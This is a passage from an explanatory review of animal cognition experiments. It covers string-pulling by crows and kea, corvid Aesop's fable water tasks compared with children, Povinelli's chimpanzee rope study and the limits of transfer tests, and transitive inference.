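With the ordinary string, three of the four crows got the meat on the first trial, and two of those did nothing to the string except pull and step. The fourth succeeded on its second trial. The researchers measured efficiency as the percentage of pulls that a crow followed with a step. It averaged 96.5 per cent after each crow's first successful pull and step. At the board, the same crows averaged 55.7 per cent and made ten times as many errors, though all four got the meat at least twice.

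The p-value for the fall in efficiency was 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the board made no difference. In that case, each crow would be as likely to improve as to get worse, so the probability of all four getting worse would be (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625. With four birds, this test could not have given a lower p-value, however much their efficiency fell.

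A crow that planned its actions might also have become clumsier, because it would still need to see to guide its feet. Both accounts can therefore explain why the crows made errors in 63 per cent of their attempts to pull and step when they hadn't looked down the hole first, compared with 9 per cent when they had. Their most common error better distinguishes the accounts. When close enough to the hole to look at the meat, they completed one pull and one step, then stopped. A crow that had worked out the method should have carried on, whereas one that relied on seeing progress had no reward for continuing.

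Only one of the four beginners without a mirror got the meat. She first succeeded on her fifth trial and improved gradually, as one would expect from trial and error. Another pulled the string 188 times without stepping on it. Two of the four beginners with a mirror succeeded, about as efficiently as the experienced crows. One of the other two seemed to find the mirror distracting and often left after looking into it.

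Two of the four crows in the mirror group succeeded, compared with one of the four in the other group, which is almost no evidence that the mirror helped. If three of these eight crows were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would put at least two of them in the mirror group half the time. The efficiency of the two successful crows in the mirror group is more suggestive, but Taylor and colleagues say the experiment needs repeating with more birds.

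They then gave all 12 crows a choice between two strings:

| Choice | Crows | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Meat or a rock, on vertical strings | 12 | 91 per cent |
| Meat or a rock, on slanted strings | 12 | 89 per cent |
| A small piece of meat or a 700-gram chicken too heavy to lift | 8 | 93 per cent |
| Crossed strings, same colour | 4 | 44 per cent |
| Crossed strings, different colours | 4 | 55 per cent |
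| Crossed strings, different patterns | 4 | 33 per cent |

When the strings crossed, the one tied directly above the meat led to the rock. The crows given patterned strings chose this wrong string significantly more often than chance. All the crows could pull up food competently by then, so pulling up food didn't require understanding how the string connected to the meat.

### Connected and broken strings

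In 2012, Taylor and two colleagues removed the early feedback. They laid two strings in loose curves on a flat surface, with meat at the far end of each, so the first pulls only took up the slack. One string was continuous and the other had a 10-centimetre gap, according to the Royal Society's *Crows do not plan their clever tricks* (2012).

No crow significantly preferred the continuous string, and only one ever got the food. Poor choices alone are unlikely to explain this, because a crow choosing at random would pick the continuous string about half the time. Most of the crows must have given up before the meat reached them, as the feedback account predicts. Taylor concluded that crows solve the ordinary problem because they "react in the moment to the effects of their actions".

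People given the same task chose the continuous string. This was worth checking because people hadn't always behaved as researchers expected in the trap-tube task, even though they understood it. But people have handled string all their lives and these crows had not, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the crows lacked foresight or just experience.

In other studies, some birds that had already pulled up food on vertical strings passed broken-string tests. Bastos, Wood and Taylor (2021), in *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task*, asked whether such experience would help kea, a New Zealand parrot known for solving string problems quickly. Seven kea with no experience of string chose the continuous string in 67 of 140 trials. The researchers then gave them a vertical string, and all but one learned to pull it up, most within two trials. The exception was missing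 its upper bill. Six of the seven took the broken-string test again and chose correctly in 64 of 120 trials. No bird did better than chance in either test.

This counts against the idea that kea imagine the effect of a pull before making it. It also shows that feedback isn't enough to teach them to choose the right string. But the kea tried to change strings in 28 of the later trials, and in 27 of these they were abandoning the broken one. They seem to have found out about the string by pulling it rather than by looking at it. Kea also like chewing string, so they may have lost little by choosing the wrong one.

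### Pulling without visible progress

Some animals keep pulling even when nothing seems to happen, which they should not do if feedback were the whole explanation. Swedish ice fishers have often reported that crows and ravens haul up their lines and steal the fish, though the birds can hardly see a fish deep in dark winter water. The birds may feel its weight, however, and nobody knows how many attempts they needed to learn to do this.

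Jacobs and his colleagues tested several members of the crow family, peafowl, chimpanzees and orangutans with coiled strings, so that the first pulls did not move the food, and most of the animals still pulled the string in. Most of the birds from the crow family chose at random between a connected and a broken string, but they gave up more often when they had picked the broken one. Jacobs takes this to mean that the birds could anticipate whether pulling would bring food. The birds may equally have seen a loose end coming towards them, which is also feedback, though of a different kind from food moving closer.

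Three apes and two New Caledonian crows chose the connected coiled string significantly more often than chance. Two orangutans also succeeded when the strings were straight, and again when a piece of paper covered part of the connected string and made it look broken. Their success with the covered string is the best evidence here for understanding a connection, because the covering changed how the string looked without disconnecting it.

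Results from cockatoos were more mixed. In *String-pulling in the Goffin's cockatoo (Cacatua goffiniana)* (Wakonig, Auersperg and O'Hara, 2021), seven of 12 birds got the food on their first attempt. Nine later chose between two strings, and six of these reliably picked a long, partly coiled string with food on it over a shorter one without. They couldn't have been choosing by weight, because the first few pulls on the coiled string lifted nothing. But they could see the food container and had already learned to choose the string that led to it.

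When the strings crossed beneath a board, all seven cockatoos that took part usually chose the string without food. They could see the crossing from a perch in front of the apparatus, but not from the top, where they had to pull. Wakonig and colleagues think training may have taught the birds to rely on the view from the top, so their failure doesn't prove they couldn't remember the crossing.

Experiments with bumblebees show that success on a broken-string test can also have a simple cause. In *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024) hid sugar water in artificial flowers under a transparent table. Bees with no experience of string chose at random between a connected flower and one with a gap in its string. Bees trained with connected strings pulled the connected one about three-quarters of the time, and they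 still preferred it when the colour of the string changed.

The bees had apparently learned to look for the lollipop shape that a string makes when attached to a round flower. Their preference disappeared when the researchers coiled the connected string. Bees that had pulled connected strings for food but could not see the lollipop shape during training also showed no preference. A bird that passes a test with straight strings might therefore be matching an image too. Image matching does not as easily explain the apes and crows that chose correctly between coiled strings.

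### Tools out of sight

Taylor concluded from the string experiments that New Caledonian crows don't plan their pulls, but they can plan in other tasks. In a metatool problem, an animal uses one tool to get another, which it then uses to get food. Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2007) had shown in *Spontaneous Metatool Use by New Caledonian Crows* that the crows would use a short stick to extract a longer one that could reach meat. The crows could see all the parts of that problem, so they might have solved it one step at a time, without planning ahead.

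Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, used a wooden screen to hide the stages of the problem from one another. In one version, a crow had a short stick. One side of the screen hid a tube containing a stone, and another hid a tube containing a longer stick. The food was in a box that opened only when a stone fell onto a platform inside it. The crow therefore had to fetch the stone and leave the longer stick while the box was out of sight. Four of the 11 crows that began with this version quickly reached the researchers' standard of 16 correct choices in 20. One of them got all 20 right, which has about a one in a million chance of happening by guessing.

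A crow could pass that version by always going for the tool it didn't already have. The next experiment ruled this out by mixing in trials where the crow began with a stone and should have ignored the sticks and taken it straight to the food. Four of eight crows learned to handle the mixed trials, two of them within 26 trials. For these eight crows, the researchers also counted it as an error if a bird picked up a tool and then inspected an apparatus before deciding where to use it, so the four that succeeded must have been using what they remembered of the hidden compartments.

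Three crows then had to choose between two pieces of apparatus that held the same kind of tool. They scored 16, 17 and 18 out of 20 when they started with a stick, but none reached the standard within 20 trials when they started with a stone. To succeed with the stick, a crow that had learned to take sticks to tubes needed only to remember where the tube was. The mixed trials are better evidence of planning, because the right choice depended on where the food was.

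These results show that some New Caledonian crows can plan, which makes it harder to argue that they failed with string because they cannot. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, also report that crows can choose a tool for an apparatus ten minutes before they can use it. But Gruber's crows had a lot of training, making an average of about 31 errors in the second stage alone, while the crows that pulled up meat on their first trial had no training with food on strings.

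A crow can also invent a useful action without understanding why it works. Neilands and colleagues (2016), in *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?*, studied the crows that dropped objects onto an out-of-reach platform but showed no preference for heavy ones. Dropping the first stone could count as insight under a widely used definition by the ethologist W. H. Thorpe, which covers any new and useful action that appears suddenly, without trial and error. More recent definitions require causal knowledge and would exclude it, because the crows ignored the weight that made the platform fall.

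A crow that knows a stone opens a box can use this fact in a plan without knowing that the stone has to be heavy. Crows might likewise be able to plan with string once they have learned what pulling does. The existing studies can't settle this, because Gruber's crows came from Grande Terre, New Caledonia's main island, and the crows at the board came from another island, Maré. To find out, an experimenter could teach crows that have passed the hidden-tool test to pull up food, then give them the coiled strings.

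## Water displacement: causal understanding or trial and error

Dropping stones into water can bring floating food closer a little at a time, much as pulling a string does. In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water rises high enough to drink. Since 2009, researchers have tested birds on a laboratory version, with stones nearby and a worm or piece of meat floating out of reach in a clear tube. Several species of the crow family have learned to choose the objects or tubes that bring the food within reach. Researchers disagree about whether this shows that the birds understand why those choices work.

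### The task and its variants

An object under water raises the level by its volume divided by the area of the water's surface. A solid block therefore raises the water more than a hollow frame of the same size, and any block raises it more in a narrow tube than in a wide one. A very light block floats and hardly raises the water, and a stone dropped on sand does not raise the sand's level. Experimenters use each of these facts to set up a choice between two objects or two tubes.

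Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery gave the problem to four rooks in 2009. The rooks had previously dropped stones to collapse a platform that held food, but had never dropped them into water. Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues report in *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning in the Aesop’s Fable paradigm* (2018) that all four dropped in stones until they could reach the worm. The rooks then learned to prefer large stones to small ones, and water to sawdust. Bird and Emery suggested that rooks could solve such problems by causal and analogical reasoning.

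Lucy Cheke and two colleagues tested Eurasian jays in 2011. *How Do Children Solve Aesop's Fable?* (Cheke, Loissel and Clayton, 2012) reports that two of four jays learned within 15 trials to put more stones into water than into sawdust, while the other two took no interest in the task. The two successful jays also quickly learned to choose objects that sank. Western scrub-jays did worse in *Western scrub-jays do not appear to attend to functionality* (Logan, Harvey and colleagues, 2016), where the two birds tested showed no significant preference for sinking objects in 20 trials, though a sample of two is too small to show much about a species.

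Researchers have tested New Caledonian crows the most. In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* (Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues, 2011), none of four crows dropped a stone into the water in five three-minute trials. The researchers then put stones on a platform beside the top of the tube, so that a crow reaching for the meat sometimes knocked one in. After an average of about 12 such accidents, the crows began to drop stones on purpose. They hadn't worked out the method in advance, which leaves open what they learned from seeing it work.

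The crows seemed to learn a good deal. Two picked up a small stone and discarded it before seeing what a small stone did to the water. Three of four did the same with a polystyrene block, although it was the same size and colour as the rubber blocks that sank. These crows may have known that something so light would be useless, or they may have rejected anything that felt unlike the stones they were used to dropping.

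Two larger sets of experiments followed, by Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, and by Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014), in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*. The table gives the percentage of drops that went to the better option:

| Choice | Better option | Jelbert and colleagues | Logan and colleagues |
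|---|---|---|---|
| Water or sand | Water | 76 | 74 |
| Sinking or floating objects | Sinking | 88 | 85 |
| Solid or hollow objects | Solid | 89 | 95 |
| Narrow or wide tube, same water level | Narrow | 39 | 64 |
| Narrow tube with low water or wide tube with high water | Wide | 87 | 79 |
| Tube with or without a hidden connection to the food | Connected | 49 | 47 |

The 39 per cent is misleading because a crow that started with the wide tube had to drop many more blocks. Jelbert's crows had 12 blocks, enough to get the meat from either tube, but they needed about seven for the wide tube and two for the narrow one. On the first drop of each trial, the crows chose the narrow tube 56 per cent of the time, which was no better than chance. Logan's team supplied only four blocks, so only the narrow tube would work, and four of six crows came to prefer it. Three of those four then switched to the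 wide tube when the water in the narrow one was too low.

A preference for narrow tubes doesn't explain those three crows' choices. But each block also moved the food further in the tube that worked, so the crows could have learned which tube to use by watching the food move. Jelbert's crows clearly needed experience with the water levels, since they all began by dropping at least three blocks into a narrow tube where no number of blocks could have brought the meat within reach.

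### Causal and arbitrary cues

If a crow has learned only that large stones go with food, it should also look for food near a large stone when the stone plays no part in delivering it. Taylor's team tested this with three of their crows. They hid meat in one of two identical tubes, then put a large stone in front of the tube with the meat and a small stone in front of the other. The crows chose the tube behind the large stone in 46 per cent of 20 trials. In the water task, they had chosen the large stone for 88 per cent of their first 20 drops.

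Taylor and colleagues argue that simple association can't explain this difference. The large stone predicted food equally reliably in both tasks, and the crows had already been rewarded many times for choosing it. But the stone no longer caused the food to come within reach.

A second version of the control, in which a tube of water marked the hidden food and a tube of sand marked the empty place, gave weaker results. The crows chose correctly in 56 per cent of searches, compared with 58 per cent of their first 20 drops in the original choice between water and sand. The 58 per cent was the average of two crows, Laura, who had put 18 of 20 stones into the water, and Caesar, who had put 15 of 20 into the sand. Laura did much worse in the search task, at 55 per cent. The evidence that crows learn causal links more easily therefore comes mainly from the stones, and from three birds.

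The two tasks differed in more than causation. In the water task, a crow had to pick up the large stone, whereas in the search task it had to treat the stone as a sign of something nearby. An animal can learn to pick up large stones without learning to go wherever one is lying. These crows had also learned earlier to find meat by the colour of the tube that hid it, which may have led them to look at the tubes and ignore the stones.

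Cheke's experiments with jays come closer to separating the role of causation from that of seeing the food move. Jelbert and colleagues report that no jay learned which of two tubes of coloured woodchips to drop stones into for a reward. In another task, a hidden experimenter pushed the food closer each time a jay dropped a stone into the correct arm of an L-shaped apparatus. *Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop's Fable tasks* reports that one of two jays learned this. The stones had no natural effect on the food in either task, so seeing the food get closer may explain why one jay learned the second. But the jays did better with real water, where they had both visible progress and a familiar kind of cause.

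Taylor's team also tested whether their crows had come to prefer heavy objects in general. When the crows had to poke food out of a crevice, they used a heavy rigid stick and a light one equally often. Crows that understood why weight mattered in water would do this, but so would crows whose habit of choosing heavy stones and blocks did not extend to objects as different as sticks.

### The U-tube

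In the U-tube task, food floats in a tube too narrow for stones. A wider tube of water stands on each side, and a hidden pipe connects one of them to the narrow tube, so stones dropped into the connected tube raise the food. Different colours and shapes mark the two wide tubes. A bird could succeed by association alone, either by learning which colour leads to food or by repeating whatever makes the food rise.

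All three jays and all four of Jelbert's crows failed. Jelbert and colleagues suggest that the birds may have had a basic idea of how water behaves, which stopped them from learning a rule that seemed to contradict it. Most eight-year-old children pass, usually by learning which tube works.

This argument uses a failure as evidence of understanding, so it needs independent support. Jelbert and colleagues acknowledge that the birds may instead have failed because they had to drop stones in one place while watching food in another. They also note that the wide tubes stood unusually close together. After Logan's team moved the wide tubes apart and gave each its own thin tube of food, one of five crows, Kitty, passed.

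The researchers then removed the colours and exposed the pipe. A bird that had worked out the hidden connection should have found this version easy, but Kitty and the other four chose at random. Logan and colleagues concluded that Kitty had probably learned which colour went with food. The crows rarely bent down to look at the pipe, so we can't tell from their failure whether they could have understood it. Kitty's success with the colours shows that a crow can learn an arbitrary rule even when the causal arrangement is confusing.

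### Starting points and learning curves

Most of these studies add up a bird's correct choices over 20 trials and compare the total with chance. One bird might choose correctly three-quarters of the time throughout, while another begins by guessing and improves until it is always right. Both could make 15 correct choices out of 20 and get the same statistical result, though only the first had a preference before the test began.

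In *'Aesop's fable' experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning in birds, but no causal understanding*, Ghirlanda and Lind (2017) analysed 23,928 choices by 36 birds, separating initial preferences from later improvement. They found strong evidence of learning in many tasks and of an initial preference in a few. dvm360's *Aesop's Fable Experiments Shed Light on How Birds Learn* (2016) reports that the group results appeared to show causal understanding in 11 of 33 experiments, but Ghirlanda and Lind found that ordinary learning could explain all 11.

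If a bird's success rate rises over the trials, it learned during the test, but the rise doesn't show whether it learned only which option is rewarded or also something about why. Children aged five to seven also need several trials to solve some of these tasks, so a slow start doesn't rule out causal learning. A bird that does well from the start is relying on something it had before the test, which could be an understanding of water, a habit from training or a liking for certain objects.

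Hennefield's team looked at smaller steps. A single trial can contain as many as 17 drops, and the bird sees the result of each one. The researchers pooled the drops from five papers on rooks, jays and New Caledonian crows, and fitted this equation to each kind of choice:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bn

Here p is the chance that the bird makes the better choice on drop n. The number a represents its preference at the start, and b represents how much it improves with each drop. The model also allowed for differences between birds and between papers. Converted from odds to percentages, the starting points for a typical bird were:

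| Choice | Birds | Chance of the better choice at the start | Increase in the odds with each drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water or sand | 22 | 35 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Sinking or floating | 18 | 55 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Solid or hollow | 11 | 98 per cent | 1 per cent, not significant |

At this rate, a typical bird needs about 16 drops before it is as likely to choose water as sand, and about 60 before it chooses water 85 per cent of the time. The estimated initial probability of choosing water has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 21 to 52 per cent, so the birds as a group had no strong initial preference for water. This is good evidence that they did not already know stones had to go into water. Ghirlanda and Lind had found a first-trial preference for water in two of three crow experiments, but a bird can learn from its early drops before the first trial ends.

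The result for sinking objects is much less certain, with an interval from 15 to 90 per cent. An initial preference became significant when Hennefield's team included all the drops instead of only the first 63 per bird.

The team then asked whether each choice influenced the next. A typical bird chose water 83 per cent of the time after dropping a stone into water, and 40 per cent of the time after dropping one into sand. Hennefield and colleagues conclude that the birds learned from seeing the food rise but not from seeing it stay put, which would be odd if they were reasoning about displacement. Some of this pattern may not reflect learning, because a bird that tends to stay beside the last tube it used will also repeat its choices. But a bird that understood the problem should have switched to water after at most one stone in the sand.

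If the birds had understood displacement, experience with one variant should also have made the next one easier. Hennefield's team found no significant effect of task order across ten tasks. When they left out three tasks that most birds had failed, the odds of a good choice rose by 43 per cent with each later task, just short of significance. The interval ran from a 1 per cent fall to a 108 per cent rise, so the result is only weak evidence against transfer. A clearer rise wouldn't have proved transfer either, because birds could do better on a later task that was easier for them. In the two papers that supplied half of the birds, the choice between solid and hollow objects came third, and crows choose solid objects almost every time from the start.

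### Do crows just like solid objects?

Crows may prefer solid to hollow objects in the water task for reasons unrelated to displacement. Logan's team gave crows solid and hollow objects of equal weight to drop onto a platform that collapsed under enough weight. Both kinds worked equally well, but 95 per cent of the objects the crows dropped were solid. Solid objects look more like the stones that crows handle in training and in the wild, which may explain the preference in both tasks. Logan's crows made the better choice in 15 of 17 first trials with tubes of water or sand and with different objects, but six of those 15 choices were of solid over hollow objects, which the same preference could explain.

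Miller, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop’s Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases*, tried to reverse such preferences before testing five new crows. They first used a dispenser that gave food for any object dropped into a tube. The crows picked a sinking object before a floating one in 29 of 30 trials, and a solid object before a hollow one in another 29 of 30. The researchers then rewarded only floating objects, or only hollow ones, until the crows preferred those. The table compares these crows with the ones in the two 2014 papers, as percentages of better choices in the water task:

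| Trials | Sinking, after reversal | Sinking, earlier crows | Solid, after reversal | Solid, earlier crows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 63 | 47 | 100 |
| First 5 | 31 | 71 | 52 | 95 |
| First 20 | 53 | 85 | 69 | 92 |
| First 30 | 61 | Not tested | 77 | Not tested |

Training had a large effect, so earlier successes with objects depended partly on which objects crows already liked to handle. This preference can't be the whole explanation, because the retrained crows still came to prefer the objects that worked. It also can't explain why crows learn to choose water over sand, because the stones are the same for both tubes.

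Miller's team ran similar tests with children aged five to ten. Rewarding the children for using floating objects did not significantly affect their choices in the water task. As a group, they preferred sinking objects from the first trial. They found it harder to choose between solid and hollow objects, picking solid ones 65 per cent of the time over 20 trials, slightly less often than the retrained crows. The children could usually make a few mistakes in that task and still succeed, because hollow objects also raised the water a little.

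In a further experiment, four crows used blue balls that floated and red cubes that sank. When a crow dropped balls into one tube, the experimenter added water with a syringe, in plain view, so the food rose. When it dropped cubes into another tube, the water leaked out and the food stayed where it was. The crows were then given both kinds of object and an ordinary tube. In the first trial, they dropped balls 49 times and cubes three times.

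The 49 drops exaggerate the preference, because the crows had only 16 balls between them and could take a ball out and drop it again. Still, Miller and colleagues reasonably conclude that reward mattered more to the crows than whether an object sank. They add that the crows may have had some understanding but been unable to resist the objects that had just earned them food.

The training also makes this result hard to interpret, because the water had risen after a crow dropped balls but not after it dropped cubes. A crow that was learning about causes from scratch could therefore have chosen the balls too, although the sight of water pouring in might have suggested another cause. The experiment is good evidence that crows don't already know that objects must sink to raise water, but weaker evidence about whether they can learn causal relations.

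Loissel, Cheke and Clayton (2018), in *Exploring the relative contributions of reward-history and functionality information to children’s acquisition*, used similar trick containers with 184 children aged 4 to 11. Reward alone never significantly guided the children's choices, and the objects' effect on the water became the dominant influence by age seven. But only about a third of the oldest children relied exclusively on that effect. It would therefore be unfair to require a crow to ignore past rewards completely before crediting it with any causal understanding.

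### Children who cannot see the water rise

Some children can solve the water task without watching the food move. In *Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback*, 55 children aged five to nine chose between two tubes, each with objects held ready above it. The experimenter turned the chosen tube so that an opaque side hid the water, and the child released all the objects at once. These are the percentages of correct choices on the first trial:

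| Choice | Ages 5 to 7 | Ages 8 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Large or small object | 76 | 95 |
| High or low water | 79 | 81 |
| Sinking or floating objects | 56 | 90 |
| Solid or hollow objects | 53 | 86 |
| Narrow or wide tube, same water level | 38 | 62 |
| Small objects or ones too large for the tube | 29 | 48 |

The older children did significantly better than chance on the first four choices, so they must have known something relevant before the test. The younger children's two successes may have had simpler causes, because they also tended to choose large objects that wouldn't fit into the tube, and the token they had to retrieve was already nearer the top in the tube with high water. Over five trials, they learned three of the other four tasks. They still got feedback after each trial, when they found out whether they could reach the token, but they did not need to see it rise gradually.

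Neither age group reliably chose the narrow tube on the first trial. Jelbert's crows had failed the same comparison, so their failure now looks like weak evidence that they understood less about water than an eight-year-old child. The researchers designed the apparatus so that animals could use it too. If crows learned as quickly when they couldn't see the water rise, that would count against the feedback explanation.

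### Why causal links might be easier to learn

Defenders of the rich explanation can accept that the birds learned by trial and error and still point out that they learned some things faster than others. If birds learn causal links faster than equally reliable arbitrary ones, that difference needs explaining. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives each cue one value for how noticeable it is, whatever outcome it predicts. Under this rule, a bird should learn about a large stone as quickly in the search task as in the water task, provided it notices the stone equally well in both.

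John Garcia and Robert Koelling found an exception to that rule in 1966. Their rats readily learned to link a taste with illness, and lights and noises with an electric shock, but had great difficulty with the opposite pairings. A fixed difference in how noticeable the cues are can't explain both results. Some animals must be biologically prepared to learn certain combinations, and Hennefield and colleagues warn that this makes fast learning a poor sign of causal reasoning.

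*Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (2011) describes how such preparation could look like physical knowledge. Natural selection may have led animals to notice the visible features that usually go with an object's useful properties. New Caledonian crows drop nuts onto hard surfaces in the wild, so they might quickly learn about the weight or solidity of things they drop without knowing how either affects the water level. This would fit their preference for solid objects on the platform, where solidity made no difference.

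That explanation requires dropping the assumption that all cues are learned equally well, and it is easy to invoke after the fact. To test it, researchers would need to specify beforehand which cues a species should learn easily. They would also need causal and arbitrary tasks in which the bird handles the same things and the food moves in the same way. Cheke's L-shaped apparatus came closest to matching the tasks, but only two jays took part, and one of them learned the arbitrary rule.

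## Whether any transfer test can decide between the explanations

When researchers disagree about what an animal understands, they usually design another version of the task. Daniel Povinelli, who built the trap-table, did this for years. But *More Rope Tricks* (Povinelli and Henley, 2020) argues that no task in which an animal handles objects can give strong evidence of higher-order reasoning, however well the animal does. Its example is a chimpanzee study that Povinelli had left unpublished for years, partly because he had come to doubt tests of this kind.

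### Seven chimpanzees and a rope

The seven adult chimpanzees had taken part in experiments for 17 years and had plenty of practice with hooks, rakes and ropes. Food sat in a cup on a wooden block at the far end of a table. The block had an upright peg and could slide along a channel towards the chimpanzee. In some trials the chimpanzee had a hook to put round the peg. In others, the experimenter draped a rope round the peg and left its near end within reach. Pulling either side of a closed loop eventually brought the block, but pulling one end of an untied rope only dragged the other end round the peg, so the chimpanzee had to hold both ends.

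The chimpanzees got the food in every trial with the hook and the loop. With the untied rope, they succeeded in only three of their first 14 attempts, but in the last six trials they ended up holding both ends in 34 of 42 attempts. Povinelli and Henley write that five of the seven had mastered the problem within three trials. Their trial-by-trial table shows that one of those five failed on the fourth trial and another on the fifth, but the learning was still fast.

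Most of the chimpanzees also came to grab both sides of the loop, although one side was always enough. They might have simply learned to grab both and pull. Grabbing both would also make sense if they understood the task, because a single side sometimes slid round the peg before the block moved, so holding both saved effort. Three other trials are harder to reconcile with understanding, because in these a chimpanzee that already held both ends of the untied rope switched to one and lost the food.

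### Familiar enough and new enough

The chimpanzees' quick learning doesn't favour either explanation, because nobody has a theory of how quickly an animal should learn this with or without an idea of force. The speed might be taken as evidence that the chimpanzees understood how a rope transmits force. Povinelli and Henley reply that the chimpanzees needed only what they could see, which was that the block stayed put when they pulled one end and moved when they pulled both.

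They think even perfect performance from the first trial would leave the question open. An animal can make sense of a new task only if the task resembles something it already knows, but that resemblance may also let it solve the task using what it has learned or evolved to notice about similar things. Researchers therefore need a task that is familiar enough to make sense but new enough that learned cues won't solve it, and they have no principle for setting that balance. These chimpanzees had spent nearly 20 years handling ropes, plastic chains and burlap sacks. Vonk (2020), in the same journal issue, agrees that researchers should not assume that any animal, even one in a laboratory, comes to a new task without relevant experience.

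Povinelli and Henley add that higher-order reasoning depends on first-order relations, but not the other way round. An animal that reasoned about force would still have to see the rope tighten and the block move, whereas an animal could respond to those sights without any idea of force. They use this point against three common objections:

- To the charge that they invent a new explanation for each result, they reply that the same explanation covers every task of this kind, including ones that nobody has devised yet.
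- To the charge that their account is less simple, they reply that the rich explanation contains everything in theirs and adds something more.
- To the charge that it is less plausible, they reply that nobody has independent evidence of what first-order reasoning can't do.

A reviewer of the paper proposed a test that might avoid the problem. A peanut lies at the bottom of a dry tube, and to get it, an ape has to carry water by mouth from a drinking nozzle and spit it in until the peanut floats up. Orangutans solved a similar problem in 2007, first spitting after nine minutes on average. Povinelli and Henley answer that apes already know how to spit water at things, and that the experimenters had removed every stick and fixed the tube in place. An ape might spit just to touch the peanut with something, then see it rise and keep going. In a later version of the experiment, at least one chimpanzee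 got the peanut by urinating into the tube. The reviewer also asked for a better test, and Povinelli and Henley admitted they had none. Povinelli co-wrote a list of 17 proposed experiments in 2008 and now thinks most or all of them have the same flaw.

The argument refutes the claim that a chimpanzee must have reasoned abstractly because it passed. But Povinelli and Henley show that perceptual relations are "sufficient" only in the sense that some set of them could have produced the behaviour. They don't show that these chimpanzees had learned those relations or were likely to apply them here. The argument also applies to people, because the students who kept chocolate away from a trap could have used first-order reasoning too. Povinelli and Henley take it as obvious that humans reason at the higher level, so their evidence for that must come from something other than tasks like these.

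### How much a pass is worth

A test can be useful without proving anything. Suppose researchers put the odds that a chimpanzee reasons abstractly, as against by association, at 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20 per cent. They choose a test that an abstract reasoner would pass with a probability of 0.8 and an associative learner with a probability of 0.2. If the chimpanzee passes,

new odds = old odds × (0.8 / 0.2) = 1/4 × 4 = 1

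The odds are now even. A failure would have multiplied the prior odds by 0.2/0.8, making them 1 to 16, a probability of about 6 per cent.

A second pass would raise the odds to 4 to 1 if the second test were equally informative. But it might just use the same apparatus in a different colour. An associative learner that passed the first test probably relied on a cue that would still be there, so its chance of passing again might be 0.9, compared with 0.95 for an abstract reasoner. A pass would then raise the odds from 1 to 1.06, and the probability of abstract reasoning from 50 to 51 per cent. Ten such passes would raise it to only about 63 per cent. Many successes on similar tasks can therefore be much weaker evidence than they seem.

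The philosopher Elliott Sober tried in 2016 to design two tests that would not overlap in this way. As in the food experiments that Call and Tomasello describe, a chimpanzee would reach for food near a person. It would reach through opaque or transparent tunnels in one test and through silent or noisy trapdoors in the other. Sober reasoned that the tasks would look different to a chimpanzee that only read behaviour, but alike to one that understood that people see and hear. Povinelli and Henley reply that the tasks share something visible, since in both the person turns round and snatches the food away. In their account of Sober's exchange with the sceptics, he conceded that he might not have made the tasks different enough.

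Their argument also casts doubt on the 0.2 in the example. Nobody knows how likely a chimpanzee with 20 years of rope experience is to pass a rope test by first-order reasoning. If the true figure is 0.8, a pass does not change the odds. The best answer to this part of the argument is to control the animal's experience, or to predict in advance how well the animal would do with each cue it might use.

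Repeated variants of a test can at least settle narrower questions. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives an example from research on infants. In 2007, psychologists reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top only when it had been helped. When that team made the climber bounce after being pushed down instead, infants preferred the puppet that pushed it. The first team objected that the new puppet shows had made the climber's goal unclear. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. These results left the original evidence that infants can judge helpfulness much weaker, though they didn't prove that infants can't.

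### Transitive inference in animals

A good control is easier to design when researchers can calculate what simple association predicts. They can do this for transitive inference, which means concluding from "A is greater than B" and "B is greater than C" that A is greater than C. In the usual animal version, the animal gets food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. It then has to choose between B and D, which it has never seen together.

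*Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-* describes the standard procedure. Training usually continues until the animal is correct more than 80 or 85 per cent of the time on every pair. In the test, the experimenter rewards both choices or neither, so the animal can't learn the answer from the test itself. A and E are poor test items because A always wins and E always loses. B and D each win in one pair and lose in another, so a simple count of wins predicts a choice at chance.

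Squirrel monkeys were the first animals to pass, at about the same rate as four-year-old children, and at least 20 species have now shown some form of the ability, according to *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*. But an associative learner can also come to prefer B. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains value transfer theory, in which the losing item in a pair picks up some of the winner's value by appearing next to it. Suppose it picks up a fifth:

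| Item | Share of its pairs that it wins | Value picked up from the winner beside it | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | None | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128 | 0.628 |
| E | 0 | 0.2 × 0.628 = 0.126 | 0.126 |

B ends up ahead of D, and all five items are in the right order, although the animal has made no inference.

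The animal's own choices can also make the reward histories of B and D unequal. Because A is always rewarded, an animal may soon stop choosing B against it, but go on choosing D against C for longer. D then has more unrewarded choices than B. Experimenters have countered this with extra training on D over E, which gives D more rewards. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* reports that animals still chose B over D. Raw reward counts therefore can't be the whole explanation, but more complex reward-based models fit the animals' choices well.

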